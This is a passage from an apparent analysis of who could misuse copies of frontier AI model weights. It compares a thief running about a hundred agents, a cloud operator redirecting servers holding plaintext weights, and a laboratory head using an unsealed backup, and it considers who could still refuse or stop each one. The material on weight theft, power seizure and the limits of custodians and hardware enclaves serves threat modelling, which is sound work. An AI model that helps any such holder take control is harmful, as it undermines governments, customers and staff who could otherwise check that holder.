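| Agents at once | About 100 | About 500,000 | About a million |
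| Newer versions | None | Until the developer stops supplying them | All of them, before anyone else |
| People who could still refuse | Hardly anyone, on this scale | The operator's technicians and managers | The laboratory's staff |
| Who could stop it from outside | Police, if they find the server | Governments, customers and the developer | A government, if it is not part of the plan |

The thief is the hardest holder to find and the least able to take over a country. A hundred agents running around the clock could commit a great deal of fraud, break into badly defended systems or help to plan an attack with a weapon. The custodian can no longer prevent these serious harms by refusing. But the thief's advantage over other people shrinks every month, and the police have the same model or a better one. For this holder, the strong claim is true about what the custodian can withhold but misleading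 about the consequences.

A cloud operator already has the machines, the electricity and people who know how to run large models. If the weights are in plaintext on its servers, an executive there needs only to redirect some of those servers. Five thousand servers would not be sitting idle, so customers would notice slower service or sudden shortages, and the technicians who moved the work would know about it. A developer that suspected this could stop sending new versions and look for another supplier, but the copies already on the servers would keep running. Hardware enclaves would help most here, because the operator can serve the model without reading the weights.

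The head of the laboratory barely needs an unauthorised copy. A backup made before the company sealed its weights would do, in a data centre where everyone answers to the head. The head already has the chips and engineers, and need not worry about the copy becoming outdated because the laboratory always has the newest model. A custodian who refused to turn a key would cause no delay. The staff could still resist by refusing to work, as long as the work needs them. Outsiders could also resist if someone had given them their own copy and chips beforehand.
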